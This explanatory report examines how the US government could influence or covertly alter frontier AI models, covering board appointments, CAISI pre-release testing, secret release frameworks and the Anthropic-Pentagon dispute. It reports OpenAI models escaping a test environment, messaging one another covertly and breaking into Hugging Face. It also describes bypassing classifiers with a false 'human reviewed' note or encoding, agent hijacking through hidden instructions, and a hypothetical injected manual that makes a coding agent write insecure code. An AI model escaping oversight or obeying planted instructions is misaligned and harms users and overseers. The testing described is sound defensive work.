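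The committee can change a model in one way, by delaying its release until the company makes it safer. Suppose Nakasone told the committee that a new model was too good at finding flaws in some widely used software. His colleagues would probably defer to him, since he knows far more about hacking than they do, and the engineers might train the model to refuse such requests from everyone. If the NSA were exploiting those flaws, it would benefit from the change without the other members knowing. This case is hypothetical, and it works only for changes that look like precautions, so Nakasone could hardly ask the committee to make a model write insecure code for a foreign ministry.

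The committee would also struggle to catch a secret change that somebody else had made. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had been passing messages to one another inside OpenAI's systems since May. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time members with no known staff can oversee a company where this happens. A few careful engineers working for a government agency would presumably be harder to notice than hundreds of AI agents.

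### What he owes the company and the government

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. A director who helped an agency plant a backdoor would breach the duty of loyalty, even if his motives were patriotic.

OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule than usual on safety and security. The conditions published by the California Attorney General (2025) require the Group's directors to consider only the company's mission in these decisions, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." That would seem to exclude the NSA's interests, although a director might convince himself that American security benefits humanity and so serves the mission. Stockholders could sue over a breach and the attorneys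 general could intervene, but only if they found out about it.

Nakasone also has a lifelong duty of secrecy to the government, which could conflict with his duty to OpenAI. For example, if he had learned at the NSA of a secret flaw in software that OpenAI relies on, he could not warn the other directors without permission, even while voting on the company's security plans. No public evidence suggests that he has faced such a conflict, but a former NSA director is more likely to face one than almost anyone else.

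The rules on work after government service limit what Nakasone can ask of the government on OpenAI's behalf, but they don't stop officials from asking him for a favor. Congress wrote them to stop companies from exploiting former officials' contacts. A general of his rank may not lobby the Pentagon for two years after retiring, and he may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that he worked on himself.

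The government also has power over Nakasone that it doesn't have over a civilian director. The Army can order a retired career officer back to active duty, and military law still applies to those who draw a pension. In November 2025 the Pentagon threatened to recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for a possible court-martial after he appeared in a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. But if the Army recalled Nakasone, he would probably lose his seat at OpenAI, because federal law bars serving officers from official matters that affect a company they direct. A military order must also concern military duties, and a vote on a company's board seems unlikely to qualify.

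### Snowden's warning and OpenAI's answer

The fiercest criticism came from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance in 2013 and now lives in Russia. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the morning after the announcement (Roytburg, 2024). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights.

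Snowden was probably thinking of surveillance, not altered models. Critics concerned about surveillance could point to December 2023, when Nakasone confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA was buying some Americans' internet records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. But the agency doesn't need an ally on the board to obtain users' conversations, since US law already lets it compel American communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages.

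OpenAI has good reason to want a director who understands state hackers. A thief who copied the weights of an OpenAI model could run it without paying OpenAI and train away its refusals. A hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023. Nakasone spent years dealing with Russian and Chinese hackers, and in 2023 he set up an NSA center whose work includes protecting American AI from theft.

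Snowden was wrong that there could be only one reason to appoint a former NSA director. But the knowledge needed to protect a company from spies includes knowing how they get in. OpenAI could also have hired security experts without giving them a vote on the board, and a famous general on the board is also useful to a company that hopes to sell to the military.

Snowden's warning is weaker when applied to altered models. A secret change requires access, leverage, secrecy and reach, and the board seat clearly helps only with secrecy and reach. An agency could confide in Nakasone more easily than in most directors, and the committee deals with the models that the public uses. But he can't change a model himself and has little formal authority over the people who can. He would be more useful as a go-between who tells an agency whom to approach, vouches for its request and steers other directors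 away from the subject. The agency might not need him even for that, because OpenAI already has security-cleared engineers working with the Pentagon. Many people are suspicious because of the NSA's dealings with RSA Security, but the agency's tie to that company was a contract, not a director.

### Executives, advisers and a government tester

Paul Christiano, who works for the government as a senior adviser at CAISI, joined the committee in September 2026. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, and Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making models behave as intended. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation made him a full director only of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment therefore seems to meet Delaware's demand for a second director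 who sits only on the Foundation's board.

At CAISI, Christiano will stay out of all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI, so he won't judge his own company for the government. The announced recusal doesn't cover his work on OpenAI's committee, where he may have to consider fixes that CAISI wants. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains that he joined because he fears that people could soon lose control of AI, a risk he puts at 15% over the next three years. He seems likely to press for slower releases and stronger safeguards, and he has said so openly.

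Executives are better placed than directors to alter a product. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit, Detachment 201: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. The Army wanted about 120 hours of advice a year from each and promised to keep them away from projects that would benefit their employers.

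Unlike Nakasone, Weil and Bosworth had day-to-day authority over people who build the products. They had also sworn an oath as officers. But a part-time reservist has to follow orders only while on duty, and a commander could not lawfully order Bosworth to alter Llama as part of his Army work. An agency could quietly appeal to his patriotism, but it could make the same appeal to an executive who had never served in the military.

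In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who was Secretary of the Army until September. He has no authority over models, and his main task is to help American allies use AI. But OpenAI also expects him to help its teams understand the "operational needs" of national security institutions around the world. Teams that understand what armies and spy agencies need may build some of it into the main model, so this is a more direct way to shape a product than a seat on a safety committee. However, Driscoll would be an odd choice as Hegseth's agent. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he left the Pentagon after months of tension with Hegseth.

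Anthropic has similar ties. In August 2025 it announced a national security advisory council with members including David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who had run the NSA's cybersecurity work. The council can only advise. Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington defense think tank and once advised Senator John McCain, has more formal power. In June 2025 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who can elect most of its board. He can help choose the people who supervise the chief executive, but his role does not extend to choosing what goes into a model. Even with these former officials in place, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms a few months later.

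No public evidence shows that any of these people has had a model changed for the government. The closest is Kolter's testimony that the committee delayed models, but he didn't say which ones, what it wanted fixed or how Nakasone voted.

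## What do government testers see before release, and what has changed as a result?

CAISI, the testing office that Christiano advises, cannot license or ban models. It sees unreleased models because their developers have agreed to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first such agreements in August 2024, when the office was still the US AI Safety Institute. The companies would give it major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the office. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

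The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the evaluations. The emphasis had also moved from safety research to national security, and officials wanted the agreements to help them follow the international competition in AI. Political leaders can also change who runs the testing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of CAISI director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

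That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. The administration was pressing the company by email in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report. A Meta spokesman said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). Meta doesn't seem to have announced since then that it has signed. Officials have more reason to want an agreement now than they did with Llama, whose weights could be downloaded, because Meta has not released the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark.

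### What the testers receive

When a model refuses to do something, such as write a computer virus, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have done it. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST acknowledged in May.

The companies have described this access in more detail than the government has. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the American and British testers got versions of Claude ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, prototypes of new filters, documents on how the filters worked and where they were weak, and the live scores that the classifiers gave each request. The scores make attacks much easier, because a tester whose request fails can see how close it came, change the wording and try again.

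OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers similar help, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor ChatGPT for misuse, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. That summer, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI's team got early access to learn how the product was built and later attacked the released version.

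CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security who give regular feedback, and evaluators from other agencies may join its tests. When the Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, its members included the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, whose representatives included the NSA. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. So when a company shows a model to a civilian standards office, intelligence agency staff may see it too.

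NIST's announcements describe the agreements but do not include their text or specify how long testers may keep a model, which agencies receive the findings, or whether an agency may use what it learns for anything besides testing.

### Whether testers can change a model

Neither announcement mentions model weights, and in 2025 the testers seem to have accessed the models through the companies' own systems. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers and switched off particular protections when they wanted to examine one part of the system. They would not have needed OpenAI to do that if they had been running the model on their own servers.

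Classified testing may work differently, because running a model on a classified network requires putting a copy on machines approved for classified information. A cloud company might hold that copy, as cloud companies do for Claude Gov, or an agency might.

Even a tester with the weights could alter only a copy, and the public would use that copy only if the company took it back and released it. The published terms don't give testers a right to change a model or oblige a developer to accept their suggestions. NIST calls the hoped-for results of testing "voluntary product improvements."

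Testers can influence a model less directly, by reporting something that leads the company to change it or leads other officials to try to stop its release. The second possibility became much more important in 2026.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models (Executive Office of the President, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." The government also helps choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

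The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If the public gets it two weeks after the partners, officials will have had it for about six weeks by then.

The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Nakasone used to hold that job, which now carries more formal say over unreleased models than his seat on OpenAI's board does. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, complained that the administration had buried the work "inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

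Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license. Frazier and a colleague called the section "conspicuously hands-off" in an article for the legal website Lawfare. Representative Don Beyer objected to this approach, saying that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review and that officials had no clear guidance on what to do about a threat they found (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

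The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day its staff went through the document with selected companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Those companies couldn't scan or photograph the final version, so they have been working largely from memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports. One source jokingly suggested that the framework's definition of a covered model was vague.

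Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. A company that learns of a problem that late will probably adjust a filter rather than change the weights.

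The most relevant reported term requires the model to stay in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's. If the environment is on the company's servers, the rule would make it harder to change the model secretly, because fewer people could reach the weights and their access would be logged. If the environment belongs to the government, officials might have a month with a copy that they could study and retrain. But the company would presumably keep its own copy and could compare checksums before releasing any version that had left its control.

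On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of their letter (ARI, 2026) included both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, and they warned that the process included the power to deny the public access to models. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared that month.

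The secret framework seems unlikely to contain a term about altering models, though it could. Several rival companies have read the document, including at least one that has a very bad relationship with the administration, and people who attended have talked freely to reporters. None of the complaints in the press is about such a term.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The accord that Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on September 29 brings in a different kind of outsider, an independent auditor or evaluator. The companies committed to four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and the external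 auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. At OpenAI, that committee would presumably be the Safety and Security Committee.

An auditor with enough access might find a change that nobody could explain. But the companies wrote these commitments to address runaway models, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, not interference by the government that hosted the ceremony. An auditor checking whether a company can detect a hacking model has no particular reason to ask who requested a line in the system prompt. The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding," while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start."

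### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

Government testing has already changed products the public uses. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block any attempt to exploit them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets the agent to follow instructions hidden in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

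British government testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Depending on the report, OpenAI fixed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August, so testing continued while OpenAI was still developing the safeguards.

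Testers found that they could get a request past Anthropic's classifiers by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it. They also got harmful exchanges past the classifiers by encoding them. Anthropic decided that patching the encoding weakness would not be enough, so it redesigned the structure of its safeguards.

In each case, the testers reported a problem and the company chose the remedy. Both companies published accounts in September 2025. NIST confirmed that CAISI's research had led to the improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The public therefore relies on the companies' descriptions, which were written after the repairs and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

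Pre-release testing is a poor way for the government to introduce a harmful change into a model. A tester could report a real flaw and recommend a fix that secretly created another, but the company's engineers write the fix and would have to miss the new flaw. It's easier to imagine a tester finding a flaw and not reporting it.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear warheads, helped Anthropic build a safeguard. It began testing Claude in April 2024 to see whether the model could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not easily judge this alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories to develop a classifier that separates worrying conversations about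 nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic was already using it on Claude's traffic as part of its system for identifying misuse.

The usefulness of a classifier with 96% accuracy depends on how many of its errors are missed dangers and how many are false alarms, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of each. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics, and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that was right 96% of the time about both dangerous and harmless conversations would catch 96 of the dangerous ones, but it would also flag about 40,000 harmless ones from students, engineers and worried citizens. Anthropic would have to check the flagged conversations by other means before acting on them.

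This is the clearest known case of a weapons agency helping to make part of a public AI product, and that part covers conversations with people in other countries. According to the published description, the tool only sorts conversations, and nothing suggests that it changes Claude's answers or sends conversations to the NNSA. But because the agency helps define which conversations are worrying, it has some influence over whom Anthropic investigates, and users can't inspect the definition. Anthropic was at least open about the project and planned to share its approach with other developers.

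### Releases delayed or restricted after government talks

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to keep a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. When it proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and described its talks with the government as collaborative (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). The public learned of the objection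 from press reports rather than from a published decision.

Officials went much further in June. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company had worked with the US government to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this testing did not prevent the order.

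The order rested on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its new models.

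Anthropic still trained a new classifier, "working closely with the government," that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it informs the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the safeguards used before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

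On June 26, the government first let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

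The new classifier comes very close to the definition of a compelled modification and probably meets it. Anthropic believed that the reported technique was minor, but it could not sell its best public model, and it made the change while negotiating to get the model back. It is hard to believe that the company would have rushed out a filter that annoyed paying programmers without that pressure. However, Anthropic didn't describe the classifier as a condition for lifting the controls, and the government has a legitimate interest in keeping hacking tools from criminals.

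The change also reached users whom a change to Claude Gov would not. Because of a dispute in Washington, a programmer at a foreign ministry who used Fable 5 to debug a login page was more likely to end up with the older model in July than in June, though the programmer would have seen a notice. An announced change could hide a covert one, since outsiders know a classifier's purpose but not everything that triggers it, but nothing suggests that this happened here. A filter that blocks requests is also poorly suited to making a model write insecure code, although it can deny good code to a chosen group.

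Anthropic's commitments also widened the testers' access. It promised to give the government early access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the evaluators, set aside computing power for government tests, and quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. Much of this extended existing work, and Anthropic had its own reasons to offer it. But the government had just switched off Anthropic's product, so the testing was not voluntary in the usual sense.

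Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed. On June 26, it released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

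OpenAI disclosed the request itself in milder terms, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) notes that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a wide release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). These accounts don't show whether OpenAI changed the model or its filters during those two weeks. If it did, people who first used GPT-5.6 in July had no earlier version to compare it with. A change made before release is much easier to overlook than one like Fable's, which millions of customers saw and were annoyed by.

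### Flaws that an agency might keep to itself

A spy agency would have loved the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. With them, it wouldn't have needed OpenAI to change anything.

In the foreign ministry example, an NSA evaluator helping with a test might learn that a certain hidden text makes a popular coding agent follow a stranger's instructions. The evaluator's colleagues could then put that text into the online manual for software the ministry uses. If a programmer there asked the agent to read the manual and write a login page, the agent would add a security weakness to the page. This attack doesn't change the developer's weights, filters or servers. It would be easier than any of the secret modifications because the agency needs no leverage to make anyone at the company cooperate or keep quiet.

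However, it is less dependable. CAISI's attack failed half the time, and failures leave traces. The agency would also lose its method once the developer fixed the flaw, even if the developer didn't know anyone was using it.

Testers spend much of their effort on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak lets the person typing it get forbidden answers but doesn't change the answers other people get, so it would not help a government influence what the model tells the public.

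Agencies could also use a model to find flaws in other companies' software. The NSA was among the organizations with access to Mythos in the spring. Such a model could search the email system or firewall that a foreign ministry relies on, and the agency could keep any flaws it found to itself. Early access would make this more valuable, because for up to 30 days the agency would have a tool that most defenders lacked. OpenAI's assurance that the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement may not rule this out, since nobody outside has seen whether testing counts as use.

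In the June order, Trump partly anticipated the problem by mandating "use, and nondisclosure requirements" for the government's access to covered models. A strict rule on use could forbid an agency to search for targets with a model it was meant to be testing. Any such rule would be in the unpublished framework.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency work with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches. That should get many flaws fixed faster. But it also gives the NSA an early look at flaws that others have found, and the order doesn't require the agency to share the ones it finds itself. Anthropic has promised to take part and to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly. The government has not publicly promised to tell Anthropic about everything its evaluators discover.

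An older rule, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, covers the decision more directly. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board that includes intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the product. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, but the board can decide to keep a flaw secret, and it does not announce when it does so. The charter also exempts some discoveries, such as the misuse of a product's normal features. An official who wanted to avoid the board could argue that a hijacked agent is just following instructions and so falls under this exemption.

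The NSA has kept a serious software flaw secret before. For more than five years it used a weakness in Microsoft Windows, which the government's own computers also ran. It warned Microsoft only after someone stole its attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the stolen code in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals.

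That history makes it unwise to rely on officials to report flaws in AI products just because they use them too. Their own use does give them some reason to, since more than a million people use GenAI.mil, and a flaw that exposes a foreign ministry's programmers may also expose the Pentagon's. CAISI has stronger reasons to be honest than an NSA member of the task force does, because it depends on companies' willingness to show it their models. A developer that learned of a withheld flaw would probably stop sharing its documents and classifier scores.

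Other testers limit how long a flaw stays secret. Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own testers, pay outside researchers for reports, and have worked with UK AISI, which describes its purpose as both informing governments and helping developers strengthen their security. British testers would not necessarily report a flaw that their American allies wanted to keep secret, but they might find it without knowing that anyone else had, and report it routinely. That check is now weaker for at least one model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had been able to test Mythos 5.

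No public evidence shows that a US agency has withheld a flaw it found while testing an AI model. Such evidence would be hard to find, because an agency can withhold a flaw without altering a file that others could examine or signing a contract that could leak.

How long a flaw can be exploited depends on how the ministry gets its model. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for everyone at once because it is a hosted product. A ministry that downloaded an open-weight model to protect itself from later tampering has to fix its own copy, and can do so only if it learns of the flaw.

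## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over a contract for months when the export control order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The dispute is the clearest example of what happens when the US government tries to coerce a frontier AI developer. The emails, memoranda and sworn statements are in court files, and two courts have ruled on them and reached opposite conclusions.

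### The negotiation and the ultimatum

Anthropic's two remaining bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding), had applied for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude. Despite the bans, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for its "all lawful uses" term.

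Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December 4 to March 4. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these exchanges as respectful. Amodei's objections were partly technical. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons alone, given how bad a mistake could be. He argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that the law had never anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also made his case publicly in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

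On February 24 Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Pete Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and never suggested the model was unsafe or compromised. But he said other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

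The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) points out that Hegseth made both threats at the same time. One implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using, and the other that the military can't do without it. These positions can be consistent, since a military should worry about a supplier that is both indispensable and unreliable. But an official who suspected a company of sabotage would be very unlikely to order it to supply more software.

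### What the Defense Production Act could force a developer to do

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defense orders he finds them capable of filling, and to put those orders ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

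The Pentagon mostly uses the Act to get parts delivered sooner. In 2020 Trump used it more dramatically, ordering General Motors to accept a government contract for ventilators, though the carmaker was already preparing to make them with a medical manufacturer.

Congress passed the Act in 1950, without usage policies or model weights in mind, and lawyers disagree about how much it covers. Much depends on what the order demands. The easiest order to defend would require Anthropic to deliver the same Claude Gov without the two bans. Anthropic would not have to retrain anything, because the bans existed only in the contract. The government could argue that Anthropic was plainly capable of filling the order and that a company's policy can't override a federal law. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of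 sale, and Anthropic could argue that the bans were part of those terms. The government might answer that the rule is about matters such as price and payment, or it might change the rule.

An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic doesn't sell a version of Claude without its trained values. The government could cite the ventilators, or point out that Anthropic has already adapted a model for a customer with Claude Gov. Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they don't hold. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases but have not settled whether choosing a model's values counts as speech. A government lawyer would say that the Pentagon was ordering a working tool rather than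 a statement of belief.

A court order to build a model could also fail in practice, because engineers can resign and those who stay can do the job badly. A model built by resentful staff would do little to reduce mistrust.

The Act offers even less support for an order to change the public Claude, because it exists to supply the nation's defense, and it's hard to see what the military would be buying. But presidents have interpreted it broadly before. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, a requirement Trump later dropped. The government also doesn't have to publish each order under the Act, so users might not hear of one.

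Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has ruled on any of these arguments.

### The president's order and the March designations

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on his social media site that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

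A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The government later conceded that no law allowed this boycott, but it never withdrew the order. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

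The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

The paperwork for the designation came afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum and called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

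Hegseth had made two designations under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic sued over both on March 9. Anthropic (2026) later told the appeals court in Washington that the formal determination had not reached it until March 19. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and one designation on March 26. The appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation.

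### What Anthropic can change after delivery

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic gave it new data, or might contain backdoors. On March 17 he swore that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Pentagon's Claude before or during an operation.

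Anthropic answered, mainly through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, that a delivered model is static and that the company cannot access it. Anthropic said it could change the model only by training a replacement, and that the Pentagon decides whether and when to install one. The government offered no evidence against this.

Before installing a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble its intended work and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The Pentagon also audited its existing Claude models for malicious or unintended intrusions but did not tell the court that it had found any.

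The government changed its argument. In a second declaration on March 24, Michael dropped the claim about an interrupted operation and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." They now feared that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

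That fear is harder to dismiss, because a developer does have access to the weights before delivery. Lin noted that the government had given no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw, but that does not establish that the tests would catch one. Prompts based on expected tasks should reveal a model that refuses orders or does poor work, but they could miss a backdoor. Several experiments have explored this weakness.

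The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which helped Anthropic in court. The concession also implied that the Pentagon could not fully inspect the models it was buying to replace Claude.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Lin ruled on August 27 under Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the section in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malicious software into the Pentagon's classified networks. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system. Lin held that this meant covert attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly disagreeing about a contract, asking questions or being stubborn.

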